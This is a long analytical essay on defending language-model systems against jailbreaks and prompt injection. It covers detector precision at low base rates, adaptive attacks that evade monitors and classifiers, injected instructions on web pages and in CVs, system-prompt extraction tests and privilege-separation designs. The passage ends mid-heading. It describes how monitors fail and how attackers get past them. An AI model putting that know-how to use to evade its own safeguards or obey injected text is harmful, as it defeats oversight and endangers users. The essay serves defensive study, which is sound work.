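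In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind against two automated attacks. The monitor cut their success rates from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but it blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as a classifier that judged each query separately. Attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded at least 97% of the time. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the defence let it through, without checking the model's answer, so these figures don't show whether evasion made the answers less useful to the attacker. They built the monitor from general-purpose models, and a monitor trained for the task might do better.

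### What a robustness claim has to report

A detection rate against adaptive attackers means little unless the reader knows what the attackers could do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tests in which the attacker knows the defence's rules. Evaluators would report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the system still does compared with an undefended one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the defence costs to run. The results above suggest a somewhat longer list. A claim that a detector is robust should state:

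- what the attackers knew about the detector, and whether they saw its verdicts or scores
- how many tries, hours and dollars they spent, and whether they were people, programs or both
- whether the operator banned accounts or limited queries during the test
- how often attacks got past the detector, how often they then worked, and how much ability the model lost
- the success rate with no detector, and the rate for each kind of attack
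- the false-positive rate at the threshold used in the test

The PIShield paper doesn't report whether the attacks in its adaptive test worked, and its main claim depends on that figure. Cunningham and colleagues come much closer to meeting the list. For their final system, they report the number of attempts, the share of live traffic flagged, and that red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and took 30 hours to find its one serious vulnerability. But within months, Zhu and colleagues used an automated attack to get nearly all their test prompts past Anthropic's latest classifier. A robustness claim therefore also needs a date, and the developer has to repeat the test as new attacks appear.

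## Can alarms be trusted when attacks are rare?

Even if attackers don't adapt, a detector can be hard to use. Nearly all of the huge number of messages it scans are harmless, so a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks. Test results usually give the detection rate, but an operator looking at an alarm needs the precision, the share of alarms that are real, which can be far lower.

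### Calculating precision

Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks make up a share πd of all messages, and flagged harmless messages make up a share (1 − π)f. By Bayes' theorem,

precision = πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless messages, so only 0.94% of its alarms are real. On a test set in which half the messages are attacks, 99% of its alarms would be real.

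Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 0.99%. Cutting false positives helps much more. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and its precision is 16%. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only 95 of the 999,900 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%.

An alarm from the original detector is still informative. Before the detector runs, a message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. An alarm raises that chance to about 94 in 10,000, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 198,000. A flagged message is probably harmless, but it deserves more suspicion than one that passes.

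*PIDS-Bench* reports the same decline for a real detector of injected instructions. Its precision is 89% when one message in ten is an attack, 43% when one in 100 is, and 7% when one in 1,000 is. At the base rate in the example, its precision would be about 0.7%.

### A warning from intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to software that detects computer break-ins. In the paper's example, a small site's machines write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of one record in 50,000.

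Even a detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% real alarms. But if the false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system, and that operators should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect.

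The argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Burglars can exploit this distrust by breaking in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

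Axelsson assumed these base rates and called for measurements of real ones. Some detectors in published tests had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the imagined site. A few came close to the requirement, so Axelsson didn't claim that good intrusion detection was impossible.

The base rate also depends on whether the operator counts messages or users. Suppose the million messages in the example came from 20,000 users, and ten of those users sent all 100 attacks. Then one message in 10,000 is an attack, but one user in 2,000 is an attacker. Judging users instead of messages therefore raises the base rate, but each honest user's messages give the detector many chances to raise a false alarm.

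### How rare attacks are

Few studies measure how common attacks are, and their results depend heavily on how researchers count. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) classed about 5% of 2.22 million chatbot conversations (110,229) as jailbreak attempts. They counted a conversation if an automated tool gave the user's side a toxicity score above 0.5.

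That rule counts someone who only swears at a chatbot and misses someone who politely asks for help with a poison. Creo and colleagues did not classify by intent because it is hard to measure reliably in real conversations. Their data also include red-teaming events at a hacking conference and a site that encouraged people to share their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations, though over 90% of the conversations come from general collections.

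Attacks in a narrower field must be much rarer. Anthropic's final jailbreak system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic, so weapons-related attacks can't have made up much more than that unless the system missed most of them. The detector in the example would have a precision of 83% at a base rate of 5%, but only 4.5% at 0.05%. An operator who used the wrong base rate could easily misjudge how far to trust an alarm.

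Injected instructions seem to be rarer still, at least on ordinary web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then checked the matches, mostly by hand and in groups, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (about one in 87,000).

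One template, which asks for a story on a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Khodayari and colleagues consider the host count more meaningful than the page count because a site's owner can plant an instruction on thousands of pages with one decision. The page count is also useful when many people post job adverts or product listings on one site.

Both counts omit injections that use none of the listed phrases, but they also include many instructions that few people would call attacks. Across all their sources, Khodayari and colleagues found about 4,000 instructions meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 meant to identify bots, compared with 1,500 meant to manipulate someone's reputation. Counting only the instructions meant to manipulate reputations would cut the total by about 90%.

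The study also shows how low the false-positive rate must be when attacks are rare. The phrase search matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 contained no injection. More than half of its matches were therefore false alarms, even though it wrongly flagged fewer than one page in 100,000. Google had the same problem in a 2026 sweep of Common Crawl, where most simple matches came from harmless text such as research papers and security articles about injections.

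Neither sweep measures how often AI agents encounter malicious injections. Agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers may plant instructions where they expect agents to go. Common Crawl also excludes private email and most social media. The rate is probably changing, since Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### A threshold set on the wrong traffic

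Operators can keep false positives low only if the threshold works on their own traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on four language models and twelve families of jailbreaks, using four detectors that read a model's internal state. They examined one detector, MTK, most closely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built MTK to follow how a prompt's representation changes as a language model processes it. The model works in successive layers, each with its own activations. At each layer, MTK ranks a bank of harmless and malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then finds the k nearest harmless prompts. If mⱼ malicious prompts rank ahead of the j-th of these, the value for that layer is

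r = (k + 1)/2 + ( m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ )/k

The value r is the average rank of the k nearest harmless prompts. If k is 2 and the nearest harmless prompts rank first and fourth, r is 2.5. Zhang and colleagues expected a jailbreak to start out near malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. MTK flags a prompt if its sequence of r values looks unusual compared with those of harmless prompts.

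Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on one model, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Their tests used equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so 95% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. If 100 in a million messages were attacks, only 0.19% of flagged messages would be attacks at the same two rates.

Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then ran it on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows how often MTK raised false alarms, and how many jailbreaks it caught after they reset the threshold using real users' prompts.

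| Model | Average AUC | False positives with the curated threshold | Detection after resetting to 5% | Detection after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

With the curated threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 93.3% on Llama 3. Much of that apparent success came from flagging far more honest prompts than the 5% limit allowed.

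The problem arises partly because MTK's reference bank also contains prompts from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore look especially normal to the detector and receive low scores, so a threshold based on them is too low for prompts from real users. The problem extends beyond MTK. On a second collection of real prompts, thresholds set with Dolly produced false alarm rates above the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, including some with a simpler detector that measures how predictable the text is.

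This criticism applies more to curated thresholds than to MTK itself. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, the main evaluation of MTK also used prompts from real users, but its published code didn't include the method for setting the threshold. Other operators' traffic may differ from both collections of real prompts, so each operator would need to set the threshold using its own traffic.

### Why AUC hides the problem

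AUC is the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01. A detector that caught no attacks at false-positive rates below 1% and every attack at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99. In the example of a million messages, it would miss all 100 attacks unless the operator accepted about 10,000 false alarms.

MTK's results show a milder version of this pattern. With false positives limited to 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average, although their average AUCs reached 0.962. On Llama 2, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% cut the measured false-positive rate from 5.4% to 1.4%, but it also cut detection by a factor of 4.6. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, only about 0.1% of alarms would be correct at either limit, though the stricter limit would produce fewer alarms.

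An average over attack families can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference bank many times while keeping the test prompts fixed. On Mistral, MTK's detection of one family ranged from 0% to 100%. They then replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with ones resembling that family. On Llama 3, detection of the family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the others fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the family fell, and average detection of the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%.

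Sometimes no threshold is good enough. PIDS-Bench trained three detectors and tested each at every threshold. None achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on harmless prompts about security. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but people who work in security send such prompts every day.

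### Checking alarms in stages

Defenders of text classifiers reply that an alarm can send the message to a stronger classifier instead of triggering a refusal. Anthropic compares this arrangement, called a cascade, to referring a case to a manager.

In the example, the first detector passes 10,094 messages to the second, including 95 attacks. The base rate among those messages is 0.94%, so the second detector has a much easier task. If it also catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages, it flags 90 attacks and 100 harmless messages, which raises precision to 47% but misses five more attacks.

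This calculation assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both tend to flag lecture notes about jailbreaks, the second will do worse on the messages the first sends it. If its false-positive rate on those messages were 10%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 8%. A second stage is therefore most useful when it differs from the first or has more information, such as the model's answer.

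People can make the final check if few enough alarms reach them. At two minutes each, the original 10,094 alarms would take about 336 hours to review, while the 190 left after the second stage would take just over six. About half of those 190 would be real attacks, which would make it easier for reviewers to stay alert. But a live chatbot can't keep users waiting for a reviewer, so human checks are better suited to banning accounts or investigating past activity.

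*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* makes a related argument for sending only uncertain messages to a more expensive model or a person. This requires scores that match real probabilities, but neural networks are often overconfident. Even accurate scores need adjusting when attacks are rarer than they were in training. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages gives a message a 90% chance of being an attack, and this is correct for that mix. If only one message in 10,000 is an attack, the chance falls to 0.09%.

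A mild response to a weak alarm also does less harm if the alarm is wrong. The operator could give a general answer, switch to a less capable model, or ask the user to confirm before an agent sends an email. PIDS-Bench notes that a user can sometimes rephrase a request that a model refuses, but a message that a filter blocks never reaches the model.

### When a low-precision alarm is worth having

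An operator can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of each error. Let L be the loss from a successful attack, c the cost of acting on a harmless message, and p the chance that a message is an attack. If acting stops the attack, it saves pL on average and costs (1 − p)c, so it is worthwhile when

p > c / ( c + L )

Suppose acting on a harmless message costs $2 in delay and annoyance, and a successful attack costs $1,000. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. In the example, 0.94% of alarms are real, so they are worth acting on, on average, even though more than 99% are false.

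The table compares the example's threshold with a stricter one that catches 60% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The figures are for a million messages, 100 of them attacks, and the 60% detection rate is invented.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 10.7% |
| Net saving if an attack costs $1,000 | $75,002 | $59,000 |
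| Net saving if an attack costs $50 | −$15,248 | $2,000 |

When an attack costs $1,000, the operator does better with the loose threshold, despite its much lower precision. Loosening the threshold catches 35 more attacks and adds 9,499 false alarms. Only 0.37% of the extra alarms are real attacks, but that is above the 0.2% needed to break even. When an attack costs $50, the operator would lose money with the loose threshold and should choose the strict one. The same reasoning can justify a sensitive filter for rare, targeted phishing, where one successful attack may be very expensive.

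These savings would shrink if attackers tried again after a block. Whether acting on alarms is worthwhile also depends on the base rate. If there were ten attacks per million messages instead of 100, an attack would have to cost at least about 1,050 times as much as a false alarm to justify acting on the loose detector's alarms, instead of about 105 times. An operator whose base-rate estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 can't use this calculation to decide whether to act on alarms unless one cost is far larger than the other.

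Adding up costs in dollars also hides who is harmed. Honest users face the false alarms, and those who work in security or biology face far more than their share, while many of the people an attack would harm never use the service.

Companies make this judgement even when they don't assign values to errors. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Its adjustable safety margin for Fable 5 covers a large fraction of the low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, though it also reduced false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch. It later changed its biology classifier so that far fewer benign requests trigger it. This is roughly how an operator should behave if L rises with a model's abilities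 and better classifiers reduce false alarms.

### Errors in the labels

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which messages were attacks. When attacks are rare, even very careful labelling can make the results badly wrong. Suppose reviewers recognise all 100 attacks in the example but mistakenly label 0.1% of the harmless messages as attacks. They would record about 1,100 attacks, eleven times the true number. A perfect detector, which flagged all 100 real attacks and nothing else, would appear to catch about 9% of attacks.

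Labels of harm can be much less accurate than that. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard, which required an answer to give someone information they could use to do harm. Much of the difference comes from the stricter definition, but an operator who used the grader's labels to estimate L would greatly overstate the damage.

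Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. If a detector flags none of n harmless messages, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Tehabsim and colleagues used 500 harmless prompts from each collection of real users' messages, so a detector that flagged none of the 500 could still have a rate as high as 0.6%. To show that a detector meets the 0.0095% rate needed for 50% precision, an operator would have to test it on about 32,000 messages, all known to be harmless, and get no false alarms.

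Missed attacks are even harder to count. In the example, the detector misses five attacks among 989,906 unflagged messages. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those messages at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

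## Can injected instructions be recognised without knowing who sent them?

"Forward this file to the accountant" is an ordinary order when a user types it to an AI agent, but an attack when the agent reads it on a stranger's web page. Nothing in the wording is harmful, so a classifier that reads the sentence alone can't tell which it is.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines an injection partly by its source, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In one respect, this makes injections easier to deal with than the painkiller question. An operator can look up where a sentence came from, because its own software fetched the web page, but it has no such record of what the nephew wants.

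A web address doesn't always show who wrote a sentence, because a respectable site may carry comments from strangers. Users can also authorise other people to instruct an agent. If a user tells an agent to do whatever her business partner asks in today's email, and the partner asks it to forward a file, the agent should forward it. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, neither of which is contained in the instruction's text.

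Language models also make provenance hard to use. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares injected instructions with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never runs the contents. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between them. The warning's author, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection the way developers can eliminate SQL injection.

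### Instructions, conflicts and malice

A detector can look for any instruction in outside text, for instructions that conflict with the user's task, or for malicious intent. Ordinary documents can cause false positives with all three approaches.

Flagging every instruction works when the agent needs only facts from a text, as when it summarises the news. But web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, and people write some documents to request something, such as bug reports and emails asking for a meeting. An agent that never saw these requests couldn't do its job. The detector might also miss an instruction phrased as a statement, such as "files like this one normally go to the accountant".

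Looking for instructions that conflict with the user's task handles bug reports better, but the detector must be given that task, as the one by Jia and colleagues is. Even then, the user may want the agent to follow a conflicting instruction. If a user asks an agent to buy a particular kettle, and the page carries a warning not to order it because the maker has recalled it, the user would want the agent to stop. A shop's instruction to rank its own kettle first, however, doesn't conflict with the task of ranking kettles. And if the user's request is as broad as "deal with my inbox", hardly any instruction in an email conflicts with it.

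A detector of malicious text would miss many injections because they ask for something harmless. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. Recruiters approve CVs every day, and this instruction is an attack only because the applicant wrote it. But the detector would probably flag the security teacher's lecture notes.

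### Injections from live web pages

These cases might matter little if most real injections were blatant. The best evidence on this comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose developers include staff of Perplexity, which makes an AI browser.

The researchers started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and that a classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had picked out. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task, and the researchers kept pages with at least four of the six votes in favour. They preserved the wording of each injection, rewrote the rest of the page to protect people's privacy, and made a matching copy without the injection. After further checks they had 32,187 pairs of pages, to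 which they added 6,488 pairs with injections from an earlier benchmark.

Browser agents differ in what they read, so each page comes in several views. HTML is the page's code, Markdown is its text with light formatting, and an accessibility tree is an outline like those screen readers use. Each detector in the table read one view of a page and was not told the user's task. The detection rates are calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report for 9,175 test pairs.

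| Detector | HTML: attacks caught, clean pages flagged | Markdown: attacks caught, clean pages flagged | Accessibility tree: attacks caught, clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98%, 1.4% | 94%, 7.4% | 92%, 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97%, 14.3% | 97%, 15.1% | 96%, 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98%, 21.0% | 97%, 21.2% | 97%, 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80%, 4.0% | 77%, 3.8% | 77%, 4.8% |
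| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98%, 66.9% | 94%, 68.7% | 98%, 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 1.4% | 16%, 6.5% | 14%, 4.7% |

The general models used a written detection policy. GPT-6 Astra caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged about one clean page in 25 but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks.

BrowseSafe-Guard is the researchers' own detector, a small model that they trained on other pairs from the same collection. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training adds a penalty that depends on how the two pages in a pair compare:

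penalty = log( 1 + exp( 0.5 − s(attacked) + s(clean) ) )

Here s is the detector's score before conversion to a probability. The penalty is about 0.97 if the two pages get the same score, and falls to 0.08 if the attacked page scores three points higher. The pages share a topic, a layout and any harmless instructions, so the detector can reduce the penalty only by responding to the injection. This removes some shortcuts other detectors rely on, though BrowseSafe-Guard may still do worse on pages from other collections.

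A stricter threshold reduces false positives on Markdown from 7.4% to 0.9%, but it also reduces detection from 94% to about 84%. Combining views increases detection. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three views counted, though this would presumably add false positives too.

These results show that software can recognise most of the injections in the collection without knowing who wrote them, but not that it could recognise the sentence about the accountant. A live page entered the collection only if existing tools had picked it out and language models then agreed that it contained an injection, so an instruction that passes for ordinary text was unlikely to get in. About 96% of the injections are explicit in style, and Chen and colleagues class only 398 as stealthy. The clean copies also lack the injection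 altogether, but to test provenance, researchers would need copies in which the same instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

Still, a whole page can contain clues about who wrote an instruction that the instruction alone doesn't. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page around it, most often because someone put English instructions on a page in another language. Whoever wrote a Portuguese recipe probably didn't add an English paragraph addressed to AI agents. Such mismatches are a reason to give detectors the surrounding text, though they won't help with an English injection on an English page.

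Recognising an injection doesn't stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues also ran 15 of the models as agents on the attacked pages and found 11,035 cases in which a model followed the injection. In 74% of them, the same model had flagged the page in the separate detection test. The researchers counted even partial moves towards the injected instruction and told the agents to finish the job without pausing for confirmation, so careful use would probably produce fewer cases. But the result is a good argument for running detection as a separate step, since a model working on another task may fail to use its ability to recognise injections.

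### When attackers revise a failed injection

Across 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded between 0.5% and 4% of the time, depending on which of seven agents they targeted. Chen and colleagues then used an automated attacker that revised each failed injection based on what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

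They repeated the test on one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
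| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but it lowered a persistent attacker's success rate by only nine percentage points. It did more against attackers with eight attempts, who may be more realistic because someone who plants an instruction on a web page often gets no feedback. The detector also hindered honest users, since it flagged 6.9% of clean pages and the agent completed about one in 15 fewer ordinary tasks.

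Blocking a page can give the attacker what they want. In 14 cases the attack met its goal even though the detector had blocked the page, sometimes because the goal was to disrupt the user's task. Users may also not notice the attacks that get through. With the detector in place, 194 attacks succeeded in changing something, such as a stored file, and in 182 of them the agent also finished the user's task.

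### A filter that held on a narrow task

Operators can also check the system's output. In April 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* compared nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round to extract them. A configuration failed if an answer scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for leakage, which usually meant the answer contained all three secrets.

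| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Failed in round 9 |
| Input screening by text patterns and a language model | Failed in round 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Failed in round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Failed in round 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | Failed in round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | Failed in round 277 |
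| Output filter | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences except the output filter | Small leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks |

Input screening, the defence most similar to the detectors above, failed first. The output filter never failed. It is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, so arguments have no effect on it.

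The perfect score shows only that no secret leaked word for word, because the researchers, like the filter, searched for exact matches. An answer that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The attacks also came from the chatbot's own user, so the comparison doesn't test instructions from third parties. Swept AI, which ran the comparison with the University of Michigan, sells security testing and recommends such testing in its conclusions.

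The filter needs a list of things that must never leave the system. An operator can write one for passwords, but not for files that a user sometimes wants to forward. The combination without the filter is arguably more relevant to injections, and its worst leak scored only 0.1. Several imperfect defences together limited the damage far better than any one alone.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

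A developer who can't rely on recognising bad instructions can keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that acts. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split an agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but can't take any actions, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions but never sees that text.

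Earlier designs of this kind passed nothing from the quarantined model to the privileged one. That is safe, but an agent can't fix a bug if it gets no information from the bug report. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, but not free text.

The security argument doesn't depend on spotting attacks, because even if an injection takes over the quarantined model completely, that model can only fill in a form. In a shopping agent, for example, it reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. Whatever the review contains, the privileged model receives one of 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs, none of which is a command. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long enough series of values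 could encode a message.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents and tested each with and without the separation.

| Agent | Tasks completed without separation | Tasks completed with separation | Attacks that succeeded without separation | Attacks that succeeded with separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
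| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros come from one fixed injection per agent, so they mainly confirm that the software enforces the design. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on how much of a document's meaning fits into the form. An email about a meeting reduces easily to a list of free time slots. A bug report loses a lot when it is reduced to a category, file numbers and line numbers, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. A task like "Do whatever my partner's email asks" would be harder still, because the developer would have to foresee every request the partner might make.

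Misleading content still gets through. A false bug report could send the agent to the wrong file, and a fake review could receive two scores of ten. The shopping agent uses the median of all the scores so that one review has little influence. Jacob and colleagues regard misleading content as a different problem from injection, but the distinction may not matter to a shopper who ends up with a bad product.

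The guarantee also covers only the text the developer quarantines. The shopping agent quarantines customer reviews, but its privileged model still reads the rest of the product page. If a seller put an instruction in the product description, as the shop with the kettle did, it would reach the model that makes the purchase. The developer could quarantine descriptions too, though this would further reduce the agent's usefulness. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust, but they can decide once for each source instead of guessing from every sentence.

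### Detectors as one layer

AI companies and the NCSC broadly agree that detection alone is not a sufficient defence. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explained that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other, and that filters on incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks. It compares recognising such an attack to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

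OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what a deceived agent can do. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a safeguard either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Asking for confirmation works well in the accountant example, because the user knows whether she wanted the file sent. But Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval.

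David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more power over the user's files than the stranger has. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can rephrase endlessly, and of any product that claims to stop injection altogether.

Limits on agents can fail too. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel, who works for a security company and contributes to OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed. Under a popular rule, an agent shouldn't combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate with outsiders unless a person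 approves its actions. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three. He wants operators to combine fast detection with automatic containment.

Anthropic's published tests support using detectors in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers that scan all untrusted text and a better response when a classifier raises an alarm, so the drop can't be attributed to detection alone. The company called the remaining risk meaningful.

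Claude Opus 5, a later model, did better still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran with a scan of incoming text and a separate check that blocks dangerous actions. Without these defences, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic ran this test itself, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic writes that its defences are not a guarantee, even together.

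Detectors are most valuable where other defences are weak, such as tasks with too much free text for privilege separation to work. They can also be cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

After an alarm, the agent could keep reading the page instead of blocking it, and ask the user before it sends anything. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an injection, so an operator that records blocked actions may discover the attack before it works.

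## Does fraud show in the words?

Fraud is a useful test of intent detection because the scammer's aim often becomes clear afterwards. If a message asked for a fee to redeliver a parcel that never existed, and the fee went to a stranger, investigators know what the sender wanted, however ordinary the message looked. Fraud also targets people, and psychologists were studying how well people notice lies decades before chatbots existed.

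### How well people and programs detect lies

Most people are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people without training or special aids judged whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. Many of them could hear or see the speaker, which a text-only classifier can't.

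Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because lying leaves few signs to find. They concluded that people mostly rely on valid signs, but that the signs are weak.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use a simple formula to show how little a weak sign is worth. Let g be the gap between the average lie and the average truth on some cue, measured in standard deviations. If lies and truths are equally common, then

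accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For older software that counts words in set categories, g is 0.26, which gives an accuracy of 55.2%. For the presence of details that someone could check, g is 0.49, which gives 59.7%.

Programs do better by combining many cues. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 text classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on equal numbers of lies and truths. That puts the detection rate about 49 points above the false-positive rate, compared with eight points for people. But a filter that was right 74.4% of the time about both lies and truths would flag about a quarter of honest messages.

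Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70% accuracy, so Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Fine-tuned language models beat older statistical methods by only 3.5 percentage points, and large language models, mostly used through prompts alone, did 1.2 points worse than those older methods. The suspected ceiling reflects the methods researchers have tried so far, not a mathematical limit. The literature search ended in March 2025, so it misses today's strongest models, and only 12% of the studies used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

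### When the topic changes

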